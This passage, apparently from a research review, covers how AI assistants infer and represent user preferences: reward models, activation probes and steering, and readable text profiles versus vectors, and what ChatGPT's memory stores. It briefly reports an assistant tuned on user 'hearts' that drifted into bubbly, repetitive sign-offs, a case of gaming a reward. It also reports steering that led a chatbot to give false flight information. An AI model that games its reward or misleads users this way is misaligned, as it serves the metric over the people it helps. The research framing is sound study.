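| (1, 1): cares about both | 0.88 | 0.50 |

All three explain the original choice equally well but make different predictions for the new pair. A hundred more choices between short formal replies and long casual ones would not help distinguish them, because each choice depends only on the sum of the two weights.

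Training still has to choose one set of weights. Reward factorization penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 for (1, 1) and 4 for each of the other two candidates, so it would choose (1, 1) from these three. The assistant would then treat the user as mildly fond of both brevity and formality, and a user who cares only about brevity would get needlessly formal replies.

A better question can help distinguish between the three explanations. Suppose the user next chooses a shorter, less formal reply over a longer, more formal one. If all three explanations were equally likely at the start, the probability of "only brevity" rises from 33% to 59%, "both" stays at 33% and "only formality" falls to 8%. A system that chooses its questions carefully can therefore learn preferences sooner than one that waits for such choices to turn up in ordinary use, which may take a long time.

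Real replies differ in far more than two ways. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes each option with 4,096 numbers. The paper points out that people use common sense to judge which difference explains a choice. A student who chose Brown University over Penn State probably wanted small classes, and nobody would conclude that the student likes names near the start of the alphabet. The standard Bradley-Terry model treats both explanations as equally plausible. The paper's remedy is to state the model's guesses in plain language so that users can correct them.

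The weights are also ambiguous in a way that no number of choices can resolve. If we replace brevity and formality with two new features, "brevity plus formality" and "brevity minus formality", weights of (1, 0) on the new features give every reply the same score as (1, 1) on the old ones. The reward factorization paper notes that infinitely many such replacements leave the predictions unchanged. A user shown only the weights (1, 0) would learn nothing about their own profile without an explanation of the features.

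### Habit, haste and circumstance

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that a choice is often not evidence of what the person wants, although the discussion so far has assumed that it always is. Developers who can observe only behaviour have to infer mental states, such as preferences, from it. Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem.

Their example is an imaginary smart pantry that restocks itself according to what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and used to cope by buying only small bags. The pantry detects that the Doritos always run out, so it orders larger bags, then more of them. It predicts consumption very accurately, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

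Haste has a similar effect. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an audit that found Facebook's feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of a different race (in the United States) or religion (in India) from the user. In a survey, the same users said they valued posts from both groups equally. Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately, did not show this pattern. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure increased the bias. Circumstances also affect what people choose. For example, people click on the top search results partly because they are at the top.

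More data improves predictions of behaviour but doesn't narrow the gap between behaviour and preference. The usual accuracy test doesn't reveal this gap either. A model that predicts someone will order steak every Friday scores perfectly when they do, even if they are trying to eat less meat. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing quick signals, such as clicks, with slower ones, such as reading an article to the end. They also suggest asking a small sample of people what they want on reflection and using the answers to interpret everyone else's behaviour.

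*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained to predict when users of Meta AI would mark a reply with a heart. Across ten versions of the assistant, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. The researchers then trained the assistant to score well on this model. In a live test, the version pushed hardest toward a high score earned 28% more hearts, but its tone became bubbly and its scores for helpfulness fell. Pushing too hard also produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often gave a heart to end a conversation warmly. This reward model served all users together, but a personal one could cause the same problem with one person's habits.

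### Tastes without words

Despite these weaknesses, an assistant can learn preferences without any effort from the user. The comparisons in reward factorization take a few minutes, but hearts and follow-up requests come from ordinary use of the assistant. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains models directly on such conversations, using the user's follow-ups as feedback. This evidence keeps arriving long after most people would have stopped updating a written profile.

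An assistant that learns from choices can also pick up tastes that the user couldn't describe. Barreto and colleagues observe that people often cannot fully explain why they prefer one reply to another, but ranking two replies requires no explanation. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for missing steps in an argument. The user may never have put the rule "I prefer derivations before intuition" into words, but an assistant could learn it from the requests.

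PRISM's participants also wrote instructions for their ideal assistant, so written instructions can be compared directly with learned preferences. In the reward factorization tests, replies that followed these instructions beat ordinary replies 61.9% of the time. Replies based on learned weights won 76.7% of the time after five comparisons and 80.2% after ten. However, the learned weights had an advantage because language models playing the participants both supplied the extra comparisons for training and judged the results. The weights may therefore have captured the tastes of the simulated participants better than those of the people who wrote the instructions.

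## Can a model's hidden view of a user be read and edited?

Users can't correct a model's view of them when it is stored as a row of numbers, so researchers have looked for ways to make it readable. One approach trains probes on a chatbot's activations and displays what they predict about the user. Another names the directions along which a preference model can vary, so that its weights can be read as statements such as "You love visual spectacle". Both also let the user edit the result and feed the edit back into the model.

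### A dashboard for activations

To train probes, Chen and colleagues needed conversations labelled with the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and such data was hard to find. They therefore had two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, play users with assigned attributes, which produced 13,900 conversations. They then recorded the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta, as it processed these conversations. The finished system works like this:

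1. *Read.* The system adds an unfinished sentence, "I think the age of this user is", and takes the 5,120 numbers $x$ that the chatbot computes at the end of it. A probe with learned weights $\theta$ turns them into a probability, $p=\sigma(\langle x,\theta\rangle)$, where $\langle x,\theta\rangle$ is the weighted sum of the numbers. Each category, such as "older adult", has its own probe.
2. *Display.* A panel beside the chat shows the likeliest category for each attribute, with a percentage. Every attribute starts as "unknown", and the panel updates during the conversation.
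3. *Edit.* The user can pin a category at 100% or 0%. The system then adds a fixed multiple of a probe's direction to the activations in ten of the chatbot's layers, repeats this for every word fragment of the reply, and shows the new answer.

The edits use separate control probes, trained on activations at the end of the user's message, without the added sentence. To test the edits, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each attribute and generated two answers to each under opposite settings, such as high and low socioeconomic status. They then had GPT-4 match the answers to the settings. Its accuracy was 93% to 100% with the control probes and 80% to 93% with the reading probes, compared with 50% for guessing.

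An edit can change more than its label suggests. When asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot offered both direct and connecting flights. With the user's socioeconomic status set to low, it said there were no direct flights. The edit made the chatbot give false information about flights, where a user might have expected it to suggest cheaper options.

Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, tried the dashboard. They asked for help with a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used a plain chatbot for one task, the dashboard's display for another, and the display with controls for the third. After six turns, the displayed age, gender and education matched participants' own reports 78% of the time. Across all turns, the display was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

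Participants strongly wanted to see the user model (6.1 out of 7) and to have the controls (6.0), although five found it uncomfortable to see what the system had inferred. Many used the controls to look for bias. One man asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and got an eight-day plan when he lowered the setting for his socioeconomic status. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. A woman who had the same experience was sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile".

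The man who asked about the Maldives also kept getting suggestions for dresses. He had said nothing about his gender, and the dashboard showed him as female. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this, in which the dashboard was wrong about the user but matched the chatbot's behaviour. Such errors are useful to someone auditing an assistant because they point to the cause of a bad answer. However, the evidence is a handful of observations, and the same words in the request could have misled the probe and the chatbot separately.

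### Word counts do about as well

To measure how much the wording alone reveals, *How High Is 0.6?* trains a simple classifier on the same conversations, using only counts of words, word pairs and short letter sequences.

| Attribute | Always choosing the commonest category | Word counts | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% | 91% |
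| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% | 95% |

Every reading probe scores within the margin of error of the word-count classifier, and every control probe scores below it. Using only the user's messages, the classifier still reaches 91% to 98% accuracy. Part of its accuracy comes from the writing style of the model that played the user. When the classifier is trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy drops to between 76% and 90%.

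The role-played users were supposed to reveal their attributes, which makes the probe results hard to interpret. If a simulated pensioner mentions grandchildren, the chatbot's activations carry information about that word because the chatbot has to process it. A probe can then learn in its own training that "grandchildren" goes with "older adult", even if the chatbot never links the two. The chatbot may well link them, but word counts already score 92% to 98%, so a probe has almost no room to score higher and show this. A fair test would need conversations whose wording doesn't give the attribute away.

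Unlike counting words, steering with a control probe's direction changes a chatbot's answers, so the direction must affect something the chatbot computes. That something might not be an estimate of the user's age, though, because a strong push could insert the idea of old age into the reply. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) found in *Reading Between the Prompts* that increasingly strong pushes made replies mention the user's group more, until a reply contained only the group's name. Researchers could test whether a chatbot normally relies on such a direction by erasing it during an ordinary conversation and checking whether the answers become less tailored to the user.

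### When a stereotype outweighs the user's own words

Neplenbroek and colleagues avoided the role-play problem by building 14,000 conversations from templates. The simulated user opens with a plain greeting or states an attribute, then asks about six foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits, which are either neutral, such as bread, or stereotyped, such as miso soup. They trained the probes only on the opening lines and included a "no information" category. A classifier that used only word counts from those lines would learn nothing about miso soup, so any change in the probes' predictions when the user mentions it has to come from associations inside the chatbot.

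In some models, the topic of conversation strongly affected the probe's predictions. With Google's Gemma 2 9B, the probe predicted an Asian user in 7.4% of neutral conversations and 98.8% of those with stereotypically Asian topics. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 0% and 24.6%.

Asking the chatbots directly would not have revealed this, because they named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time when asked "What is my race?" and similar questions. But when a user who had mentioned such topics asked Llama for a story about visiting a festival from "my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

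Stating an identity reduced the effect but did not always remove it. When users introduced themselves as white and then discussed topics associated with another group, Gemma's probe predicted the other group more often than the stated one. Llama's probe predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

Steering towards the stated identity worked well. The chatbots then gave the user's own group the highest probability in more than 77% of conversations, and in every conversation for many groups. Steering towards "no information" mostly failed, and some replies mentioned the stereotyped group more often than before. On a dashboard built this way, a user could correct a wrong guess but could not make the assistant stop guessing.

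### Training one representation to read and to write

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a single method for both reading and editing a chatbot's hidden view of its user. After a conversation, they ask the chatbot multiple-choice questions about the user and record the probability of each answer. They compress the chatbot's hidden state $h$ into 128 numbers, $v=Ah$. They then give a second copy of the chatbot the same questions without the conversation, and add $Bv$ to its hidden state. They train $A$ and $B$ until the second copy answers as the first one did. The second copy gets information about the user only through $v$, so those 128 numbers must contain whatever information about the user the answers depend on.

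On Llama 3.1 8B, editing $v$ changed the answer about the chosen attribute 78% of the time. An edit of the same size made directly to the full hidden state changed it 21% of the time, and a random edit 13%. The advantage was smaller on two other models. These rates are for answers to questions about the user. For ordinary replies, such as film recommendations, Holmov and colleagues give examples but no rates.

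The edits also changed the answers about other attributes 37% of the time on average, so a user who corrected their income might also alter the chatbot's estimate of their education. This result casts doubt on the assumption behind Chen and colleagues' controls that a chatbot represents each attribute independently.

Holmov and colleagues also checked whether probes trained on explicit statements, as in *Reading Between the Prompts*, work on natural conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect and every category counts equally, these probes scored 0.99 on explicit statements but 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on the 128 numbers scored 0.67 on natural conversations. An answer counted as correct here if it matched the chatbot's own choice in the multiple-choice test, which may be wrong about the user. The test's fixed set of answers may also lead the chatbot to make guesses it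 would not otherwise have made.

### In real conversations, the topic matters more

Guessing a user's real demographics is much harder. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used about 34,500 real conversations whose users had reported their own demographics. Probes on two chatbots usually beat simple guessing, but their best scores on the same kind of scale were about 0.4, or 0.7 when there were only two equally common categories. A more powerful model, Kimi K2.6, had to name each user's attributes outright. It did better than always choosing the most common group on only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency. Together with Holmov and colleagues' results, this suggests that a chatbot's estimates of its user can be fairly readable and still often wrong.

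The researchers then added questions about salaries, benefits, medical care, law and politics to the end of these conversations. Average salary recommendations differed by at most $571 between demographic groups, but recommendations in individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000.

Much of that variation came from the topic of the conversation. In one of the two datasets, a regression on features of the conversation and its author accounted for 78% of the variation in Llama's salary advice, and topics were the strongest predictors. Talking about luxury travel raised the recommended salary, while talking about budget travel or job hunting lowered it. Some links are hard to explain. For example, people who had talked about pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor.

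Conversation topics can lead a model to answer demographic groups differently even if it never estimates who the user is. Younger people discuss job hunting more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. If a younger user saw "age 18 to 34" on a dashboard, they might blame their age for the low figure, but changing the age setting would not remove the job-hunting conversation. The effect may differ in practice because the researchers paired users' conversations with questions those users had never asked.

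### Turning a preference model into words

Wojtowicz and colleagues start from a model of people's choices instead of a chatbot's activations. Their method, weights to words, first needs a vocabulary for the kind of choice in question. For films, it builds one in five steps:

1. *Sample.* A program draws 100 pairs of films, some very similar and some very different.
2. *Explain.* A language model writes five reasons for preferring each film in a pair.
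3. *Condense.* The language model groups the reasons into themes and turns these into ten named dimensions with a description of each end. "Humor intensity", for example, runs from "Not Humorous" to "Very Humorous".
4. *Score.* The language model compares pairs of films on each dimension, and a Bradley-Terry model converts its verdicts into a score for every film.
5. *Locate.* Each film also has a description made of 4,096 numbers. A regression finds the direction $v_k$ in that space along which the scores for dimension $k$ rise.

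The steps so far involve no user. When a user picks one film over another, the system computes the difference $\delta_t$ between the two films' descriptions and measures it along the ten directions, $u_t=V^{\top}\delta_t$, where the columns of $V$ are the $v_k$. The personal model then learns ten weights $\theta$ instead of 4,096.

After each choice, the user sees what the model would conclude on the three dimensions where the two films differ most, such as "You aren't into action intensity". In one version the user keeps or removes each statement, and in the other they can move it along a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". Each response becomes a number, and the average for dimension $k$ is $\bar\theta_k$. A removed statement counts as zero. If "You like humor intensity" appears four times with a value of 1.2 and the user removes it twice, the average is 0.6.

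The system rescales these averages to the size of the weights that the choices alone would give. They then act as a prior, a starting assumption that the choices can revise. The final weights are those that minimise

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\sigma\big((2y_t-1)\,u_t^{\top}\theta\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2+\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

where $y_t$ is 1 if the user picked the first film and 0 otherwise. The sum is the same Bradley-Terry loss that trains reward models. The term with $\lambda$ keeps the weights small, and the term with $\mu$ pulls them towards the user's edits. An edit is therefore a piece of evidence and not a command. If $\mu$ is small, someone who sets action to "skip" but keeps choosing action films can still end up with a positive weight on action.

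### Separating the names from the edits

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance. In one, 450 people judged which of two responses to a moral dilemma was more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch. Each person made 20 choices, and the researchers measured how well a model fitted to all but one of those choices predicted the remaining one.

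A third of the participants saw no statements about themselves. Their choices were used to compare the named dimensions with the same number of random directions. For everybody else, both models used the named dimensions but only one used the edits, so the gains from edits are in addition to the gain from the named dimensions. The table gives the gains in percentage points of accuracy, with effect sizes (the average gain divided by the spread of gains across participants) in brackets.

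| What the researchers added | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions in place of random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Edits by keeping or removing statements | +4.5 (0.39) | −0.7 (−0.08), not significant |
| Edits on a five-step scale | +2.3 (0.17) | +2.6 (0.24) |

The named dimensions produced the largest gains and required no work from the user. They predicted choices at least as well as the ten directions that capture the most variation between the options, a stronger baseline than random directions. Edits had smaller effects, and keeping or removing statements about films didn't help. Edits were most useful after only a few choices, and their advantage faded as choices accumulated.

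The gains from edits also depend on choosing $\mu$ well. The figures above use settings that the researchers selected after the experiment on data from other participants. With the settings used during the experiment, the two kinds of edit added 1.8 and 1.1 points for dilemmas and 0.1 and 0.5 points for films, and only the 1.8 was statistically significant. Wojtowicz and colleagues recommend a pilot with about 50 people before using the method on a new kind of choice, so an assistant that deals with many kinds of choice would need many pilots.

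Participants nevertheless preferred the profiles that included their edits, in both experiments and with both kinds of edit. They did so even when keeping or removing statements in the film profiles had not improved the predictions, so a user's satisfaction with a corrected profile is weak evidence that the correction made it more accurate.

### What the labels leave out

The profile displayed in Weights to Words is faithful to the personal model, whose only weights are the named ones. But the method achieves this by replacing the larger preference model with a small new one, so it can't show users what a reward model already running inside an assistant has learned about them. The names are also approximate. For example, "emotional depth" is a direction fitted to a language model's judgments of films, and a user may mean something else by it.

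Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how much of the difference between options their dimensions capture:

| Kind of choice | Named dimensions | Share of variation between options |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 10 | 15.1% |
| Films | 10 | 14.6% |
| Wines | 15 | 17.2% |
| Chatbot replies | 15 | 6.2% |

These percentages are shares of the variation among items, not of people's preferences, which the paper doesn't measure. Films differ in countless ways that hardly anyone cares about, such as the first letter of the title, so 15% of the variation could contain most of what matters to viewers. But it could also miss something important. For example, no dimension represents a love of one director's films, so the model would have to attribute that viewer's choices to whatever those films have in common, perhaps visual spectacle. Coverage is lowest for chatbot replies, the case closest to an AI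 assistant, and Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test that vocabulary on people.

Researchers who read a chatbot's activations choose the labels in advance, so anything else the chatbot computes about a user stays unlabelled. Chen and colleagues' four attributes, for example, would not show that a conversation about job hunting had lowered a salary recommendation.

A display of activations can also respond to an edit that makes little difference to the results. In the recommender that Mamie and van den Bergh re-ran, rewriting a user's profile moved the model's activations smoothly in a consistent direction. But the probe they trained to predict from the activations which genre a user mostly reviewed was right only 44.9% of the time, while always answering "romance" would have been right 53.0% of the time. The activations grouped profiles by their wording rather than by the users' tastes.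 A user watching the activations on a screen would have seen them change immediately when the profile switched from romantic comedies to crime thrillers, although the recommendations barely changed.

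## Does a readable profile make the assistant less accurate?

A profile of a few sentences leaves out most of a person's history. A vector or the full history can hold more, so a user who wants a profile they can read may have to accept worse answers. Researchers first measured this loss of accuracy in recommender systems, where they could check each prediction against what the person rated or bought.

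### Predicting a star rating

*Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) presents a recommender of the kind Radlinski and colleagues had proposed. The recommender finds the five features that matter most in a person's reviews, such as a hotel's swimming pool. A language model then condenses five reviews about each feature into a profile of at most 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. GPT-2, a small language model, uses the profile and the title of a film or hotel to predict the person's rating from one to five stars. Matrix factorization, a standard competing method, learns a vector for every user and every item from all the ratings.

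| Average error, in stars | Amazon films | TripAdvisor hotels |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 0.686 | 0.599 |
| Text profile | 0.679 | 0.610 |

The average user had written about 60 film reviews or 33 hotel reviews. The vectors did slightly better on both datasets under a measure that penalises large errors more heavily, but the two methods were nearly level on either measure.

Mamie and van den Bergh fixed faults in the published code, which had used the test data to choose the best version of the model, and then reran the method with the original profiles. The method was still accurate, with average errors of 0.687 stars for films and 0.618 for hotels.

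The test was less convincing, because it contained only items the user had already chosen and reviewed. Ranking the films by popularity, in the same order for every user, scored 0.898 out of 1, compared with 0.945 for the text profiles. Mamie and van den Bergh therefore set a harder task. For each of 200 users, they mixed one film the user had liked with 99 the user had never reviewed, and recorded how high each method ranked the liked film. A score of 1 means it was ranked first, and 0.5 is the score expected by chance.

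| Method | What it learned to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | Rank chosen films above others | 0.806 |
| Popularity | Nothing about the individual | 0.697 |
| Vectors | Predict ratings | 0.547 |
| Text profile, film titles | Predict ratings | 0.542 |
| Text profile, titles and descriptions | Predict ratings | 0.510 |

Vectors trained to predict ratings did just as badly as text, so the readable profile was not the cause. But the result also weakens the original finding, because two methods that hardly personalise can easily be equally accurate. In the text version, the match between a profile and a particular film explained only 4% of the variation in predicted ratings with titles alone, and 16% with descriptions.

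### Finding the right item

A fairer comparison needs text profiles optimized for ranking. Tan, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization*, used reinforcement learning to produce them. A language model writes several profiles from a user's history, and an embedding model converts each one into a vector. The language model gets a higher reward when this vector is close to that of the item the user chose next and far from those of other items. It also gets a reward if it can pick that next item from a list using only the profile.

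Every user had at least 20 past interactions. The finished system used the profile and the user's ten latest interactions to rank 100 candidates, one of which was the user's real next choice. The table shows how often that choice ranked in the top ten, which would happen 10% of the time by guessing. For the vector models, it shows the best of those tested.

| Domain | Trained in the same domain: vectors | Trained in the same domain: profile | Trained on clothing: vectors | Trained on clothing: profile |
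|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 57% | 41% | – | – |
| Books | 67% | 63% | 37% | 50% |
| Electronics | 58% | 35% | 29% | 33% |
| Sports | 61% | 46% | 38% | 42% |
| Google local reviews | 66% | 78% | 34% | 48% |

When trained on the domain being tested, vectors beat profiles in four of the five domains, by 4 to 23 points. When both methods were trained only on clothing, profiles did better in every other domain. The profile explains only part of that advantage, because a version that used the ten latest interactions as text, without any profile, also beat the vectors in every new domain. Adding the profile improved on that version by 1 to 4 points.

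*Bridging Personalization and Control in Scientific Personalized Search* (Mysore, Dhanania and colleagues, 2025) compares two editable profiles within one search system. It adapts a design that Mysore and others introduced for recommendation in 2023. The more readable profile is a list of concepts, such as "fair classifiers", each linked to the papers in the user's history that it describes best. A user can switch a concept off or reword it, and rewording makes the system reassign the papers. The other profile lists the papers, and the user can only include or exclude them.

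On computer science searches, a system with no personalisation scored 0.293 on a scale where 1 means the relevant papers come first. Using concepts raised the score to 0.312, and using the list of papers raised it to 0.322. Another system, which gave the model the user's most relevant past paper but had no editable profile, scored 0.324. Across four sciences, concepts achieved 59% to 74% of that system's gain over no personalisation, and the list of papers achieved 83% to 98%.

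A search query makes up for much of the accuracy lost by using concepts instead of a list of papers. When Mysore and colleagues ranked results with a query, the concepts scored 2% to 3% below the list, but the gap grew to between 10% and 18% when they used the profile alone. An assistant that answers a specific request is closer to the first case, whereas one that makes unprompted suggestions has only the profile to use.

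### Judging replies

For language assistants, *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models that read a summary of the user with reward models that receive a vector. The researchers trained a summariser and a reward model in alternation. The summariser writes a summary of the user's past conversations, and the reward model reads it before scoring two replies. The summariser receives a higher reward when those scores make the user's real choice more probable under the Bradley-Terry model. The main alternative tested was variational preference learning, which represents the user as an embedding of 512 numbers.

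| Test | One model for everybody | Vector | Full past conversations | Untrained summary | Trained summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats or dogs | 44% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Rabbits or birds, after training on cats and dogs | 50% | 45% | 73% | 86% | 94% |
| Helpfulness or honesty | 58% | 58% | 60% | 60% | 69% |
| PRISM participants | 60% | 60% | 60% | – | 63% |

Text and vectors both worked almost perfectly on the cats and dogs. When the animals changed, the vector did no better than guessing, while the trained summary still usually identified the favourite. In the third test, a reward model given the user's true priority in one sentence also scored 69%, so the summaries had captured nearly everything useful. A version with four possible priorities was harder, and the trained summary scored 62% compared with 71% for the true description.

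The untrained summaries show that readable text isn't automatically useful. One described a user who preferred replies about cats as liking "short, factual information". Even with GPT-4o's summaries, a larger reward model scored only 59% in the third test.

A model trained to write profiles that improve predictions may learn to help the scorer instead of describing the person. *RLPF* introduced rewards for summaries that help a language model predict a user's next activity, with an extra reward for brevity. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the profile-writing model in a similar system for job seekers sometimes added a list of jobs the user might like. The system now penalises such additions. Without the penalty, users reading their own profiles could mistake the system's predictions for a record of what they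 had done.

### Reward models with legible parts

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, dispute that legibility must cost performance. They studied reward models made of several small scorers, called experts, and a router that gives each expert a weight for the prompt at hand:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(x)\,r_k(x,y)$$

With ordinary training, the router spreads weight almost evenly and the experts behave almost identically. The researchers added penalties for spreading weight over many experts, for neglecting some experts altogether, and for experts whose scores rise and fall together. The experts then specialised, and a language model could describe each one from the prompts that activated it. One description was "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem".

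General accuracy fell slightly, from 84.8% to 83.8% on one dataset and from 72.9% to 70.2% on another. The benefit appeared when Wang, Mu and colleagues froze the experts and adjusted only the router, using 50 comparisons that favoured one quality, such as humour or scientific rigour. Averaged over seven qualities, accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%, compared with a rise of 9.6 points to 53.5% with ordinary experts. Just five comparisons raised accuracy by about 14 points.

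Most of this advantage came from tastes that the general model got wrong, such as a preference for creative language. The ordinary experts still did better on factual accuracy (89.2% compared with 83.6%), which the general model already favoured. A legible reward model may therefore best suit users with unusual tastes.

It's less clear that users could read it. The descriptions list the kinds of prompt an expert handles, but not what it rewards. Someone who learned that the mathematics expert's weight had increased would still not know what the system had inferred they liked about answers to mathematics problems.

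### What a summary loses, and what it carries over

A summary drops exact details, which matter for some tasks. When Tan and colleagues had a language model predict ratings from the profile alone, its predictions were off by 1.5 to 1.8 stars on average, compared with 0.8 to 1.1 stars when it had the full history. The history includes the user's scores for other items, which make it easy to predict the ratings of someone who gives nearly everything four stars.

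The same omissions can help with other tasks. A language model was tested on identifying the next place for Google reviewers who had about 75 past reviews each. It was correct 22% of the time when it read all the reviews, 35% with the profile alone, and 51% with the profile and the ten latest reviews. One-off visits probably obscured the pattern in the full list. Combining a summary with recent events gave the best result in all five domains, which suggests that an assistant can use both.

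Vectors also lose detail. Nam and colleagues suspect that their competitor's method was limited by compressing everything about a user into a fixed number of values. *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (2025) tested whether embeddings help a model write book reviews in a user's style. On a measure of word overlap with the user's real review, a model without personalisation scored 0.174. An embedding of how the user differs from others raised the score to 0.184, and adding text from the user's past reviews raised it to 0.278.

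A text summary can also be used with other models, since any language model can read it, while only a model that has learned to interpret a vector can use one. Nam and colleagues put their summaries into GPT-4o's prompt without retraining the model, and the personalised replies beat its ordinary ones 72% of the time.

These studies suggest roughly how much data text and vectors each need, although they don't vary the amount for both side by side. With about five conversations per person, as in PRISM, trained summaries had a small lead. At 33 to 60 reviews, text and vectors predicted ratings about equally well. With 20 or more purchases per person and tens of thousands of other shoppers to learn from, vectors usually won in the same shop. But the profile system won for the Google reviewers, who had the longest histories, so the number of events alone doesn't determine which works better. Whether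 the system has trained on the same kind of choice seems at least as important. An assistant that helps with recipes one day and a tax return the next will often face choices unlike those it trained on, which favours text.

### Simulated users and real ones

Many of these results depend on invented users. The users who valued either helpfulness or honesty were built from dataset labels, and the 50 comparisons for each legible reward model represented a quality rather than a person. The 72% win rate for GPT-4o is based on a reward model's judgments, not those of users.

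*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) measured what such substitutes can hide. The study used 550 real conversations from 50 users, and human annotators checked a readable profile at each of three stages.

1. *Extracting facts about the user.* Annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the statements when the conversations were real instead of synthetic. In over half of the uncertain cases, the model had generalised too far, for example by deciding that someone "is learning French" after one translation request.
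2. *Choosing which facts matter.* People considered about 20% of the statements relevant to a new request. Language models selected 40% to 60%.
3. *Writing the reply.* Even when the models received only facts that people had judged relevant, 54.6% of the personalised replies were no better than generic ones.

Language models were also poor judges of the replies. They all gave higher ratings than people did, and the best model's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.37 with human ratings. Several models gave higher ratings to replies with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning", which made no difference to the human ratings.

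Some of these errors are easy to repair because the profile is text. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the annotators' judgments to flag doubtful statements, then had the language model revise them. In a trial with 250 statements, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%. But the annotators were judging other people's conversations and often disagreed with one another. The study is a reason to expect less of readable profiles, but it didn't test vectors, so it doesn't show that unreadable profiles do better.

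The comparisons based on real ratings and purchases hold up best against this criticism. They suggest that text is less accurate than vectors trained on the same kind of choice, but more accurate when the domain changes. In reward models, the advantage of summaries over vectors shrinks to about 2.5 points on PRISM, and only for people whose earlier conversations were in the training data. All the personalised reward models did poorly for new participants. The large gains for legible experts remain untested on real people. On PersonalLLM, a benchmark with simulated users, legible experts gained 2.5 points from adaptation, while ordinary experts lost slightly.

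There is even less evidence that edits improve accuracy. When Ramos and colleagues had a language model add a new liking to 200 profiles, more matching items reached the top ten. Mamie and van den Bergh's edits barely changed the rankings. In Mysore and colleagues' study, two of the authors stood in for users and edited profiles for 30 searches. The share of relevant papers in the top 20 rose from 75% to 81% with concepts and to 82% with the list of papers. In the weights-to-words experiments, hundreds of people could edit statements about their own choices, but the gains were small.

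## What do today's assistants store, and how much do they show?

The recommenders in those experiments usually worked from a single profile. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude can draw on several stores at once, including past chats, written instructions and connected apps such as email. Their settings pages show some of what they have gathered, but the amount varies by company and has changed several times since 2024.

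### ChatGPT's saved list

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in April 2024 as a list of short entries, which users could open and delete one at a time. OpenAI said in its 2026 announcement that this system wrote entries only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July.

ChatGPT usually saved memories without being told to. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 80 regular users who requested their ChatGPT histories under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated them for research. The files recorded each use of ChatGPT's memory tool, so the researchers could match every memory entry to the message just before it. They found 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 users.

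To find out who had started each entry, the researchers searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "save", "add to memory" and "forget". Only 84 entries (4%) followed a message with such a request, and the researchers attributed the other 96% to ChatGPT. The search could miss requests such as "Keep in mind that I'm vegetarian", which contains none of the words the paper lists, and could mistake "How can I save money?" for a request because it contains "save". The listed words are also all English, although 48 of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. But even if the search missed two requests for every one it found, ChatGPT would still have started 88% of the entries.

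GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled 28% of the entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing specially protected kinds of data, such as health information. These shares are rough. When two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand, about a quarter of the model's labels differed from theirs, which is nearly as large as the 28% share itself.

The model also found psychological information in 52% of entries, and its classifications for this category matched the researchers' 93% of the time. The share is less alarming than it sounds, because nearly three quarters of these entries recorded "desires", a category that includes the ordinary preferences and goals a memory feature is meant to record. Other entries were more intimate, such as one noting that the user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family.

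Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the memories as directly grounded in what users said, but the figure measures the share of an entry's words that also occur somewhere in the user's history, including earlier memory entries. A long history contains most common words, so even a false entry could score well. When the researchers compared entries with only the message that triggered them, the overlap was 47%.

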